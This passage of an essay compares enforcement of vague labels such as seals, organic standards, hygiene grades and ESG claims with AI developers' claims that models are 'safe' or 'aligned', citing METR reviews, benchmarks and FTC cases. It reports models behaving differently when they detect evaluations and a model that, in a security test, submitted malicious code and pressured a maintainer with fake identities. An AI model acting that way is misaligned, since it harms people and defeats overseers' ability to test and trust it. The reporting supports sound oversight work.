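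Krieger and colleagues give the example of a New York case from 2000, in which an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged both problems but still ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

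Deference became more common. District courts deferred in 20 to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the rate rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when they had to rule on something unobservable, such as the employer's motives. Judges in that position are like buyers of a credence good, who must rely on the signs the seller provides.

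Krieger and colleagues also found that employers benefited almost as much when judges deferred to a policy without examining it as when they examined it and found it adequate. Each policy that a judge deferred to cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two thirds, after allowing for the judge's politics and the type of case. Each policy that a judge examined and found adequate cut them by about 70%. An employee who began with an even chance of winning would therefore have about a 25% chance if the judge deferred to one policy, and about 23% if the judge examined it and found it adequate.

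These figures don't prove that deference decided the cases, because a judge who already favoured the employer might have cited its policies to justify the result. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the pattern. It was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise ruled for employees more often, and it also held in a type of ruling where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. But the sample ends in 1999 and excludes disputes that never reached a written opinion.

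A judge would be wrong to decide that a fund was sustainable just because its manager had a sustainability committee. In the ESG cases, regulators at least checked whether staff had done the promised reviews.

### Who pays the certifier?

Firms usually pay the outside certifiers who inspect them. A certifier that rejects too many applicants loses income, and one known to be lenient may attract more of them.

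TRUSTe started in 1997 as a non-profit that awarded privacy seals to websites, and it became a for-profit company in 2008. Its published rules required every member to be recertified each year. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, and had recertified sites whose privacy policies still described it as a non-profit. TRUSTe agreed to settle in November 2014 and paid the FTC $200,000. TRUSTe's chief executive called the problems isolated and said the company had done most of its reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

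As in the ESG cases, the agency enforced a promise about procedure and did not decide whether the websites deserved their seals. The economist Benjamin Edelman (a different Edelman from the sociologist) had already examined that question in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009). He reasoned that a seal is useful only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. He checked TRUSTe's members against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, gave each one a new email address, and used a test machine to install any programs they offered. SiteAdvisor then counted the junk mail and looked for spyware.

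Edelman reported in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

Edelman blamed adverse selection, the problem Akerlof described in the market for used cars. Dubious sites gain a lot from a seal, and TRUSTe's requirements were too weak to keep them out. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that no member needed to change anything in response.

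TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that about 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. It could also have pointed out that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's seal did not cover. For example, a site's privacy policy can allow it to send users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. These are fair points, but visitors probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, so a seal that allowed sites to send that much email at best measured the wrong thing.

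A rival seal called BBBOnline had somewhat stricter requirements, and Edelman found that it had some positive value. Its members also paid for their seals, so payment cannot fully explain TRUSTe's results.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence about payment. Industrial plants there had to hire their own auditors to measure pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the regulator put randomly selected plants under a different system. The regulator assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, had other staff repeat some of the measurements, and later added a bonus for accuracy.

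Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues. Under the new system, auditors reported much more honestly and the plants reduced their pollution. Because several changes were made at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. It does show that auditors who had been helping plants tick boxes could do real checks when their incentives changed.

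Companies that use a label can also weaken it by gaining influence over its rules, even if every certificate remains accurate. Jaffee and Howard (2010), in *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards*, studied two labels that grew out of social movements and then attracted large food companies. They argue that corporations used their role in writing the standards to protect their profits and existing practices.

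In 2002 Arthur Harvey, an organic blueberry farmer from Maine, sued the USDA for allowing synthetic ingredients in processed organic food. An appeals court agreed in 2005 that the 1990 organic law prohibited them. The industry's trade association lobbied Congress, which amended the law later that year, so organic food may still contain synthetic vitamin C. A similar dispute arose over fair trade coffee in 2011, when the main American certifier left the international fair trade system and began to certify large plantations as well as cooperatives of small farmers.

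Supporters of looser rules can reply that such rules reach more producers. If a strict label covers 1% of the world's coffee and a looser one covers 10%, the looser label does five times as much good even if it helps each farmer only half as much. That seems right for the farmers, but it is less reassuring to a customer who started buying the coffee because of the strict rules and does not know they have changed.

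### Grades in restaurant windows

The best-known evidence that a compulsory label can improve conduct comes from Los Angeles County. In January 1998, inspectors began giving each restaurant a card with a letter grade for hygiene, and most cities in the county soon required owners to display it in the window. The grade measures something close to what diners care about, inspectors visit unannounced, and a restaurant with a C cannot replace it with a different label.

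Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that the grade cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than it would have with a B. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital admissions for food-related illness and found that the cards had cut them by 20%. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and supporters often cited the hospital figure.

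That figure has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) expanded the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that one of the state's worst salmonella outbreaks had hit Southern California a few years before the cards, peaking in Los Angeles around 1994. Admissions then fell as the outbreak faded. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, where the outbreak was milder, so part of the recovery looked like an effect of the cards. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

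Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stood by their conclusion that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of the state. They acknowledged that the difference was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. This could be true of chains, which operate in several counties, but it does not explain why admissions had been falling since 1994, so the critics' argument seems stronger.

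Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Diners probably responded to the cards, and scores rose, but it is uncertain whether fewer people got ill. The reliability of the scores also depends on the inspectors. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) analysed more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, and the Transparency Policy Project summarises the results as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

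More recent evidence from San Francisco is somewhat encouraging. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the city and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A special warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions there by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second.

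### Companies that keep quiet

Strict enforcement could also fail by discouraging true claims. Academics use "greenhushing" to describe companies doing more for the environment than they advertise. In a 2017 article in the *Journal of Sustainable Tourism*, Xavier Font and colleagues compared audits of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with the businesses' websites. The websites mentioned only about 30% of what the audits showed the businesses were doing.

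However, fear of regulators does not seem to have been the main reason. The owners thought that guests had come to enjoy themselves and did not want to hear about recycling. So when a company keeps quiet after a new law, some of that silence may have nothing to do with the law. (It is a small study of guesthouses and similar businesses, and an airline's lawyers may think differently.)

In a 2011 paper, Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell modelled how the threat of punishment can make companies disclose less. A company in their model may have both good and bad results, and a campaign group may punish it for publishing only the good ones. If the company publishes nothing, outsiders cannot be sure that it is hiding something, because they do not know whether it has measured all of its results. Under some conditions, the company therefore publishes less than it would without the threat. The model shows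 that the Canadian government's worry about its own law was coherent, but it does not measure how large the effect was.

A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring every company to publish the same figures, as Los Angeles did with restaurant hygiene grades, so that no company could hide a bad result by staying silent. That works for kitchens because inspectors can score them all in the same way. It would be much harder for a contested word like "sustainable".

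### The five cases compared

The table applies the four tests to the earlier cases. The scores are judgments, and a reasonable person could change several of them.

| Case | Did conduct change? | Does the rule measure what buyers mean? | Can outsiders check? | Is it hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Natural" food | Little: companies mostly changed labels | Poorly: the FDA's policy leaves out pesticides | Partly: the packet lists ingredients, but there is no agreed standard | No: "simple ingredients" is available |
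| "Organic" food | Yes: certified farms have to follow the rules | Mostly: it covers pesticides but not health | Mostly: through inspections and residue tests | Mostly: a cheat has to falsify records |
| ESG fund cases | Partly: staff completed more reviews, with little known effect on holdings | No: they tested only the manager's own promise | Partly: holdings show broken exclusions but not skipped reviews | No: a manager can promise less |
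| Fund-name thresholds | Partly: much renaming, and some sales that may have had other causes | Partly: the fossil fuel limits do, but managers define the 80% | Partly: revenue is easier to check than a manager's method | Partly: "Screened" is available |
| Green claims | Unclear: companies changed advertisements, perhaps not products | Partly: a specific claim can be true but trivial | Partly: anyone can read the label, but the company holds the evidence | Partly: a company can pick its most flattering fact |

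Enforcement produced the most meaningful standards for organic food and the least meaningful for "natural" food and in the ESG cases. One difference is that the organic standard regulates what farmers do, whereas the ESG cases only held managers to what they had said. A rule about conduct is harder to satisfy by editing a document. The fund-name thresholds combine both kinds of rule.

How much a business would lose by giving up the word probably matters as well. Suppose organic certification costs a farmer $250 an acre in extra work and earns her an extra $400. She will change how she farms to get it. Now suppose a €100 million fund would lose a tenth of its money if it dropped "sustainable" from its name. At fees of 0.3% a year, the manager would lose only €30,000 a year. If better data and a new portfolio would cost more than that, he will change the name. A regulator can make renaming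 less attractive by also covering the words a fund might use instead. The EU's ban on generic green claims does this to some extent, because it applies to any vague environmental praise and not only to a list of words.

Independent checking also goes with better results, but the comparison does not make clear who should pay for it. Organic farmers pay their own certifiers, just as websites paid TRUSTe. The organic certifiers may do better because the USDA accredits them and writes the standard they apply, so they cannot lower the standard to attract customers. They can still miss fraud, as Randy Constant's fake organic grain showed.

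Five cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Organic food is the only clear success, so anything unique to it looks like a cause, such as farmers asking for the law. It has also had a national standard since 2002, while the EU's ban on generic green claims is ten weeks old. The cases are also not a random sample, because a label that caused no trouble would have produced few lawsuits to study.

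Other evidence supports some of these explanations. The Gujarat experiment assigned plants at random, so it is much stronger evidence that auditors' incentives matter than any comparison of food labels with funds. ESMA found that funds with more holdings to sell were more likely to change their names, which supports the point about the cost of compliance.

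## What do AI developers mean by "safe", "responsible" and "aligned"?

AI developers have no agreed standard for "safe" or "aligned". Each developer decides what it is promising, and can use the same word to describe its intentions, its procedures, a test score or the model itself. By contrast, a farmer who sells "organic" carrots has to meet a national standard and have her farm inspected.

AI developers can use "safe" to describe almost anything. They usually use "responsible" to describe the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and employs a "responsible scaling officer". "Aligned" describes a model whose aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend.

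De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 public documents on safety from three chatbot companies. The companies spread responsibility across themselves, their users and governments, but left it unclear who would answer for a failure. The study was a close reading of a small sample, so it shows how companies talk about safety, not how safe their models are. De and colleagues define safety to include equal access and inclusion, which many engineers would leave out, so "safe" is contested in much the way Gallie described.

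### Five kinds of claim

A safety claim is easier to assess if you ask what would make it false. The five examples below are all from Anthropic. The first two come from *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced closer access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The fourth is a heading in the *Risk Report* (August 2026). The other two come from 2025 announcements, one about filters against "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting forbidden help out of a model) and one about the model Claude Opus 4.5.

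| Kind of claim | Anthropic's words | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | "We want to be publicly accountable for the decisions we're making" | Proof that the company does not want this |
| Procedure | "METR will publish the results of its risk assessments" | METR finishes an assessment and no results appear |
| Measured result | "over 95% of jailbreak attempts were refused" | Test records that show a lower figure |
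| Risk judgement | "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" | Evidence of a larger or likelier harm, if people agree on what "low" means |
| Property of the model | "the most robustly aligned model we have released to date" | An earlier Claude model that was better aligned, on some agreed measure |

Hardly anything could disprove the mission claim. A company can want to be accountable and still withhold evidence for reasons it considers good.

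The procedure claim is much easier to check, and METR published an assessment three weeks later. But a company can have a procedure and fail to apply it everywhere. In May 2025 Anthropic began using filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Those filters did not run on the company's chats with contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This gap resembles Goldman's half-completed ESG questionnaires. Outsiders know about it because Anthropic disclosed it in its August report.

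The 95% figure came from a test of an early version of such filters. Anthropic ran about 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks against a model, and the filter cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. This result covers only the attacks in the test and applies only to conversations where the filter is running. A developer can therefore publish an accurate refusal rate while some of its conversations run without the filter.

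Even years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a company judged its risk correctly. Suppose a company rates the risk "low", meaning a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% if the company were right and 90% if the true annual chance were 1 in 100. Words like "low" also have no fixed scale. Anthropic moved its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, and a reader cannot tell whether that means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

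In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the danger levels in developers' safety frameworks differ so much between companies that outsiders struggle to compare them or to verify that a model has crossed one. They warn that this could start a race to the bottom, and propose deriving common thresholds from expected harm.

The claim about Opus 4.5 avoids some of these problems by making a comparison, but it could be true of a badly aligned model if the earlier ones were worse. Like Cruise's "safer than a human driver", it also needs data on both things being compared, and in this case the seller holds nearly all of it.

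### Benchmarks, certificates and report cards

Developers support many of these claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that anyone can run on different models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure safety at all. For each of dozens of models, they combined the results of ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' results on each safety benchmark tracked their capability scores.

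Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on general ability and 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 on a safety benchmark. The rank correlation is 0.9, where 1 means identical order. A developer whose new model came top of the safety benchmark could advertise a safety advance, although almost any gain in general ability would have raised the score.

Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with a model's general capability. The correlation was roughly 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and for ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. But more capable models did worse on a benchmark of dangerous weapons knowledge, because they knew more. The researchers used the term "safetywashing" for cases where a company misrepresents a gain in general ability as a gain in safety, and proposed that safety research use measures that do not simply rise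 with capability.

A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful to a buyer. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses, patients who use it are safer, whatever the cause. The correlation matters more to someone who wants to know whether a developer put any work into safety, or whether a model that can do more damage has also become less prone to doing it.

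These correlations describe models from 2024. A newer problem is that some tests meant to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous have become too easy. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models also now score too well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether they can automate research for the tests to tell them apart.

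Some developers also have certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how companies manage AI, published in December 2023. The company must have a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds, and an outside certifier checks that it does. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 under a headline about "responsible AI". The headline was reasonable, because the certificate is evidence of how a company runs itself. The certificate is poor evidence that a model is safe, because the standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers. Michael Power's point about auditors also applies to certifiers, who can check a management system more easily than the work it governs. The company also chooses and pays the certifier, as TRUSTe's members did.

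Scorecards come from outsiders the company does not pay. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that had earlier called for a pause in AI development, graded seven developers on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its planning against existential risks. The graders had to rely mostly on what companies published or told them, so a developer could gain marks by disclosing more without changing its models. More disclosure has some value, but as with ESG ratings, another group could choose different indicators and reverse the order.

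### Why "aligned" is harder to measure than a coal holding

An analyst can work out how much of a fund is in coal by adding up its coal holdings. A model's behaviour is harder to check because it can't be listed in full and may change when the model is being tested.

People can give a model an unlimited number of instructions, so testers can only try a sample. By the usual statistical rule, a model that does nothing wrong in 10,000 tests probably has a true failure rate below 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still allow up to 30,000 failures a day. This limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, and the rare, strange situations that worry people most are the hardest to include.

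A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently when it does. In the diesel scandal exposed in 2015, Volkswagen had programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. A similar problem can arise in a model without anyone programming it in, because a model trained on a lot of text about AI testing can learn what a test looks like.

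Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 out of 2,000 real conversations. If it behaved the same way in tests, 10,000 tests would produce about five failures, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%. But if it recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 1,000 can reveal a failure. The chance that testers see no failures is then about 61%, and they would get the same result from a model that never misbehaves.

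Anthropic includes the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" in the limitations of its August report. Under another heading, it warns that models might have stronger "covert capabilities", meaning abilities they do not show testers. The report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which is unusual because the assessment concerns whether Claude can be trusted.

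A study from October 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows how far a model's words can differ from its conduct. During a security test that July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no evidence of real harm. When the institute replayed the situation, telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful, so it might well have got a good score on a benchmark of moral judgement.

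The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but some of the improvement may come from better recognition of tests, since their outputs more often identified the situation as a test. The original test shows that a model can pass its developer's own checks and still do something the developer calls seriously wrong. It does not show how often the product on sale would do this, because it ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

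Even with a perfect test, outsiders would depend on the developer for information. A fund has to publish its holdings, but only the developer can see how it trained a model, what went wrong inside the company, and what its unreleased models can do. Anthropic's August report covered an internal model called Model 2 that the company had no plans to release.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's attempts to judge its own risks under outside review are the best-documented example of this in practice. One of those risks is that AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI so much that nobody has time to make it safe. Anthropic's safety framework sets an early-warning threshold for this acceleration.

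In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) explains that the comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI. The statement was closer to a risk judgement than a measured result. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the report and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

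METR saw the private version and calculated from its figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The published sentence was arguably accurate, like the rug label that claimed "50% more recycled content", but most readers would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was comfortably below two.

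In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it disagreed about the threshold, which it thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed. METR (2026) had also reviewed this section of the February report, and in May it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

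On the same day, METR published its own estimate of the acceleration. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main public evidence, an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4.

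This estimate measures something slightly different from what Anthropic described in August, so it does not by itself refute Anthropic's claim. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed, and hiring and other factors for the rest. If the overall rate is 2.0 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to only 1.8 times. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic left its own doubts out of the public version.

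Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic and METR now agree that the company has reached the threshold, but they may not agree on when.

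### Who controls the review?

"Outside evaluation" can mean very different arrangements. METR reviewed Anthropic under at least three sets of terms in the autumn of 2026, and a fourth set is meant to govern later reviews.

For the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

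The November assessment went much deeper. METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, saw internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that confidential details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

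The reason for the redaction is plausible, because a company worried that AI progress is too fast wouldn't want to publish details that could speed it up. But the same details are commercially valuable, so an outsider can't tell how much of the redaction protects the public and how much protects the company. METR told readers that they had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, which makes the assessment itself a credence good for them.

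Under the fourth set of terms, from the October announcement, six METR staff have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what they publish and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). These terms are better for outsiders, although "the design of its models" could cover a lot.

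EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a reservation from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face. She thinks the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can currently repeat the most important parts of METR's analysis.

METR took no payment for the November assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, so it avoids the most obvious problem with certifiers. It still depends on the company for access, and it acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One of the evaluators had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed both the dropped check and the job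 offer, and had a colleague without the conflict review that evaluator's work. No public body chooses, pays and checks METR, whereas the regulator in Gujarat did all three for its pollution auditors.

### Safety-washing, and the case for public promises

Critics doubted the industry's ethical language long before these reviews. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had helped write the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, accused the guidelines' supporters of "ethics washing". He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. The final text listed "critical concerns" instead.

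*Beware safety-washing*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, applies the idea to AI developers. It defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a company's priority, when that is untrue. A company might pick whichever kind of safety is most convenient, or set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. The second is an example of what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The post argues that such a company loses its incentive to do the harder work, since it already has the public's approval.

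A reader of the post replied that greenwashing is easier to identify, because anyone can look at a company's emissions but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. He thought that work against sexist or hateful answers made AI safer, and feared that people would use "safety-washing" as a "bludgeon" against researchers with other priorities. This is a good objection to calling every disagreement about priorities safety-washing, but a much weaker one to using the term for a company that falsely claims to run a filter on every chat.

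Defenders of public commitments argue that even a self-serving promise gives others something to hold the company to. Anthropic's August report supports them to some extent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, changed his mind because the company revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He was less happy about the November redactions, but accepted them as necessary to get an assessment at all (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). He wants Congress to see the full version.

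Specific promises are easier for outsiders to dispute than general ones. METR could dispute "not yet by a factor of 2" because Anthropic had named a number and had a threshold to compare it with. If Anthropic had said only that it took the risk seriously, METR would have had nothing to correct. A developer that sees this may publish fewer numbers, as Invesco did with its ESG percentages.

A developer can also change the commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies, and all twelve include a process for updating them. Updates are sensible because the field changes every few months, and they can make a rule stricter. But the same company judges whether it has met its commitments and can change them. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical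 weapons. It listed both changes near the front of the August report, so readers could at least compare the old commitments with the new ones.

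## How have regulators and courts treated claims about AI so far?

No American regulator or court seems to have decided yet whether an AI model is "safe" or "aligned". The completed cases concern narrower claims, such as an accuracy rate, a promise of zero bias or the name of a driving feature. Ten states are now suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly over what it told the public about safety. Judges might have to rule on the word "safe" in one of those suits, but they could also decide all of them on narrower facts.

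### Claims that somebody could test

Workado sells software that estimates whether a person or an AI program wrote a text. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), it claimed that the software was over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that independent testers had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss. The agency said this was because the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. The software may therefore have worked better for a teacher checking essays than for an editor checking blog posts.

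The FTC approved a final order against Workado in August 2025. Workado may not advertise how well its detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It also had to email customers about the settlement, and it must send the FTC a compliance report each year for four years.

IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software for home security systems worked with "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for this and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it advertised. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that test results from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, also undermined the company's claims. IntelliVision agreed to make claims about accuracy or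 bias only if it has reliable tests to support them.

"Bias" is a contested word, but "zero" made the claim easier to disprove, as "all" did for California Naturel's "all natural" sunscreen. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson wrote separately that the agency was not deciding what bias means, and that a statistical difference between groups does not always show it. But IntelliVision had not told buyers which meaning it intended, so in his view it had to be able to support every meaning they could reasonably take from the claim. A developer that calls its model "safe" without defining the word would find that standard very hard to meet. This is only one commissioner's opinion, although he became the agency's chairman the next month.

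Evolv sells weapons scanners used in schools, hospitals and stadiums. It advertised that they used AI to detect all weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops. According to the FTC, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student in October 2022. School officials made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. In a complaint quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC called the phrase "weapons detection" "solely a marketing distinction" because the scanners detect only metal.

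Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, as the BBC reported. It had to stop making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The right to cancel is unusual among these cases because it helped customers who had already relied on the claim, while most of the other terms only govern what a company may say in the future.

In September 2024, Texas settled a similar case over error rates with Pieces Technologies, which makes software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. The Texas Attorney General announced that the company had made deceptive claims about accuracy. The state thought the figure "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on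 AI*.

A severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to prove. If the rate is per summary, doctors would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident in it. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one doctor. The company can also lower the rate by narrowing what it counts as "severe".

Texas required Pieces to explain in its advertising what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, but it did not set an acceptable hallucination rate. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024), but Pieces paid none. The state's announcement referred to false statements about "accuracy and safety". Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement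 concerned only its hallucination rate. If that is right, the state mentioned "safety" in its publicity, but the remedy had little to do with it.

The SEC has brought cases over "AI washing", which means exaggerating how much a business uses AI. In one of the first, in March 2024, it penalised Delphia, an investment adviser that said it used its clients' personal data to make its AI better at picking investments. The SEC found that Delphia had never used the data this way. The firm had admitted this to the agency's examiners in 2021 but kept making the claim in some places until 2023. Delphia paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC only had to establish whether Delphia used the data, not how well the AI worked.

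All five companies settled, so no judge tested the evidence. The agencies compared claims about a quantity or a capability with a test, a training record or an incident. They did not have to define a virtue label such as "safe AI", and the claims were too specific for the companies to easily dismiss as puffery.

### The order the FTC took back

In December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier AI order that had banned a company called Rytr from selling any service for writing reviews or testimonials. Rytr's writing tool could produce customer reviews, and the agency alleged in 2024 that these contained details its users had never supplied. For example, a user who typed a few words about a shampoo could get a convincing account of what it had done for her hair. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

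The commissioners had split 3–2 over the case, with Ferguson voting against it. After he became chairman, the agency reopened the order as part of the Trump administration's plan to remove obstacles to AI. It concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation. It also said that the possibility of misuse was not a reason to condemn a tool.

The Rytr decision was a retreat, but on a different question from the one in the Workado case. The FTC had accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive other people, not of lying to those customers about what the tool did. The decision therefore leaves the substantiation rules unchanged, and a developer that advertises a refusal rate it cannot support is still at risk. The commissioners voted 5–0 in the IntelliVision and Evolv cases, and the agency both started and finished the Workado case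 after the change of administration.

Since then, states have brought the larger cases. Bloomberg Government described an early one in *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* and predicted that other states would adapt its arguments to their own consumer protection laws. State laws against deception are mostly similar to the federal one, but many let an attorney general seek penalties for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot do.

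### Is "Autopilot" a lie?

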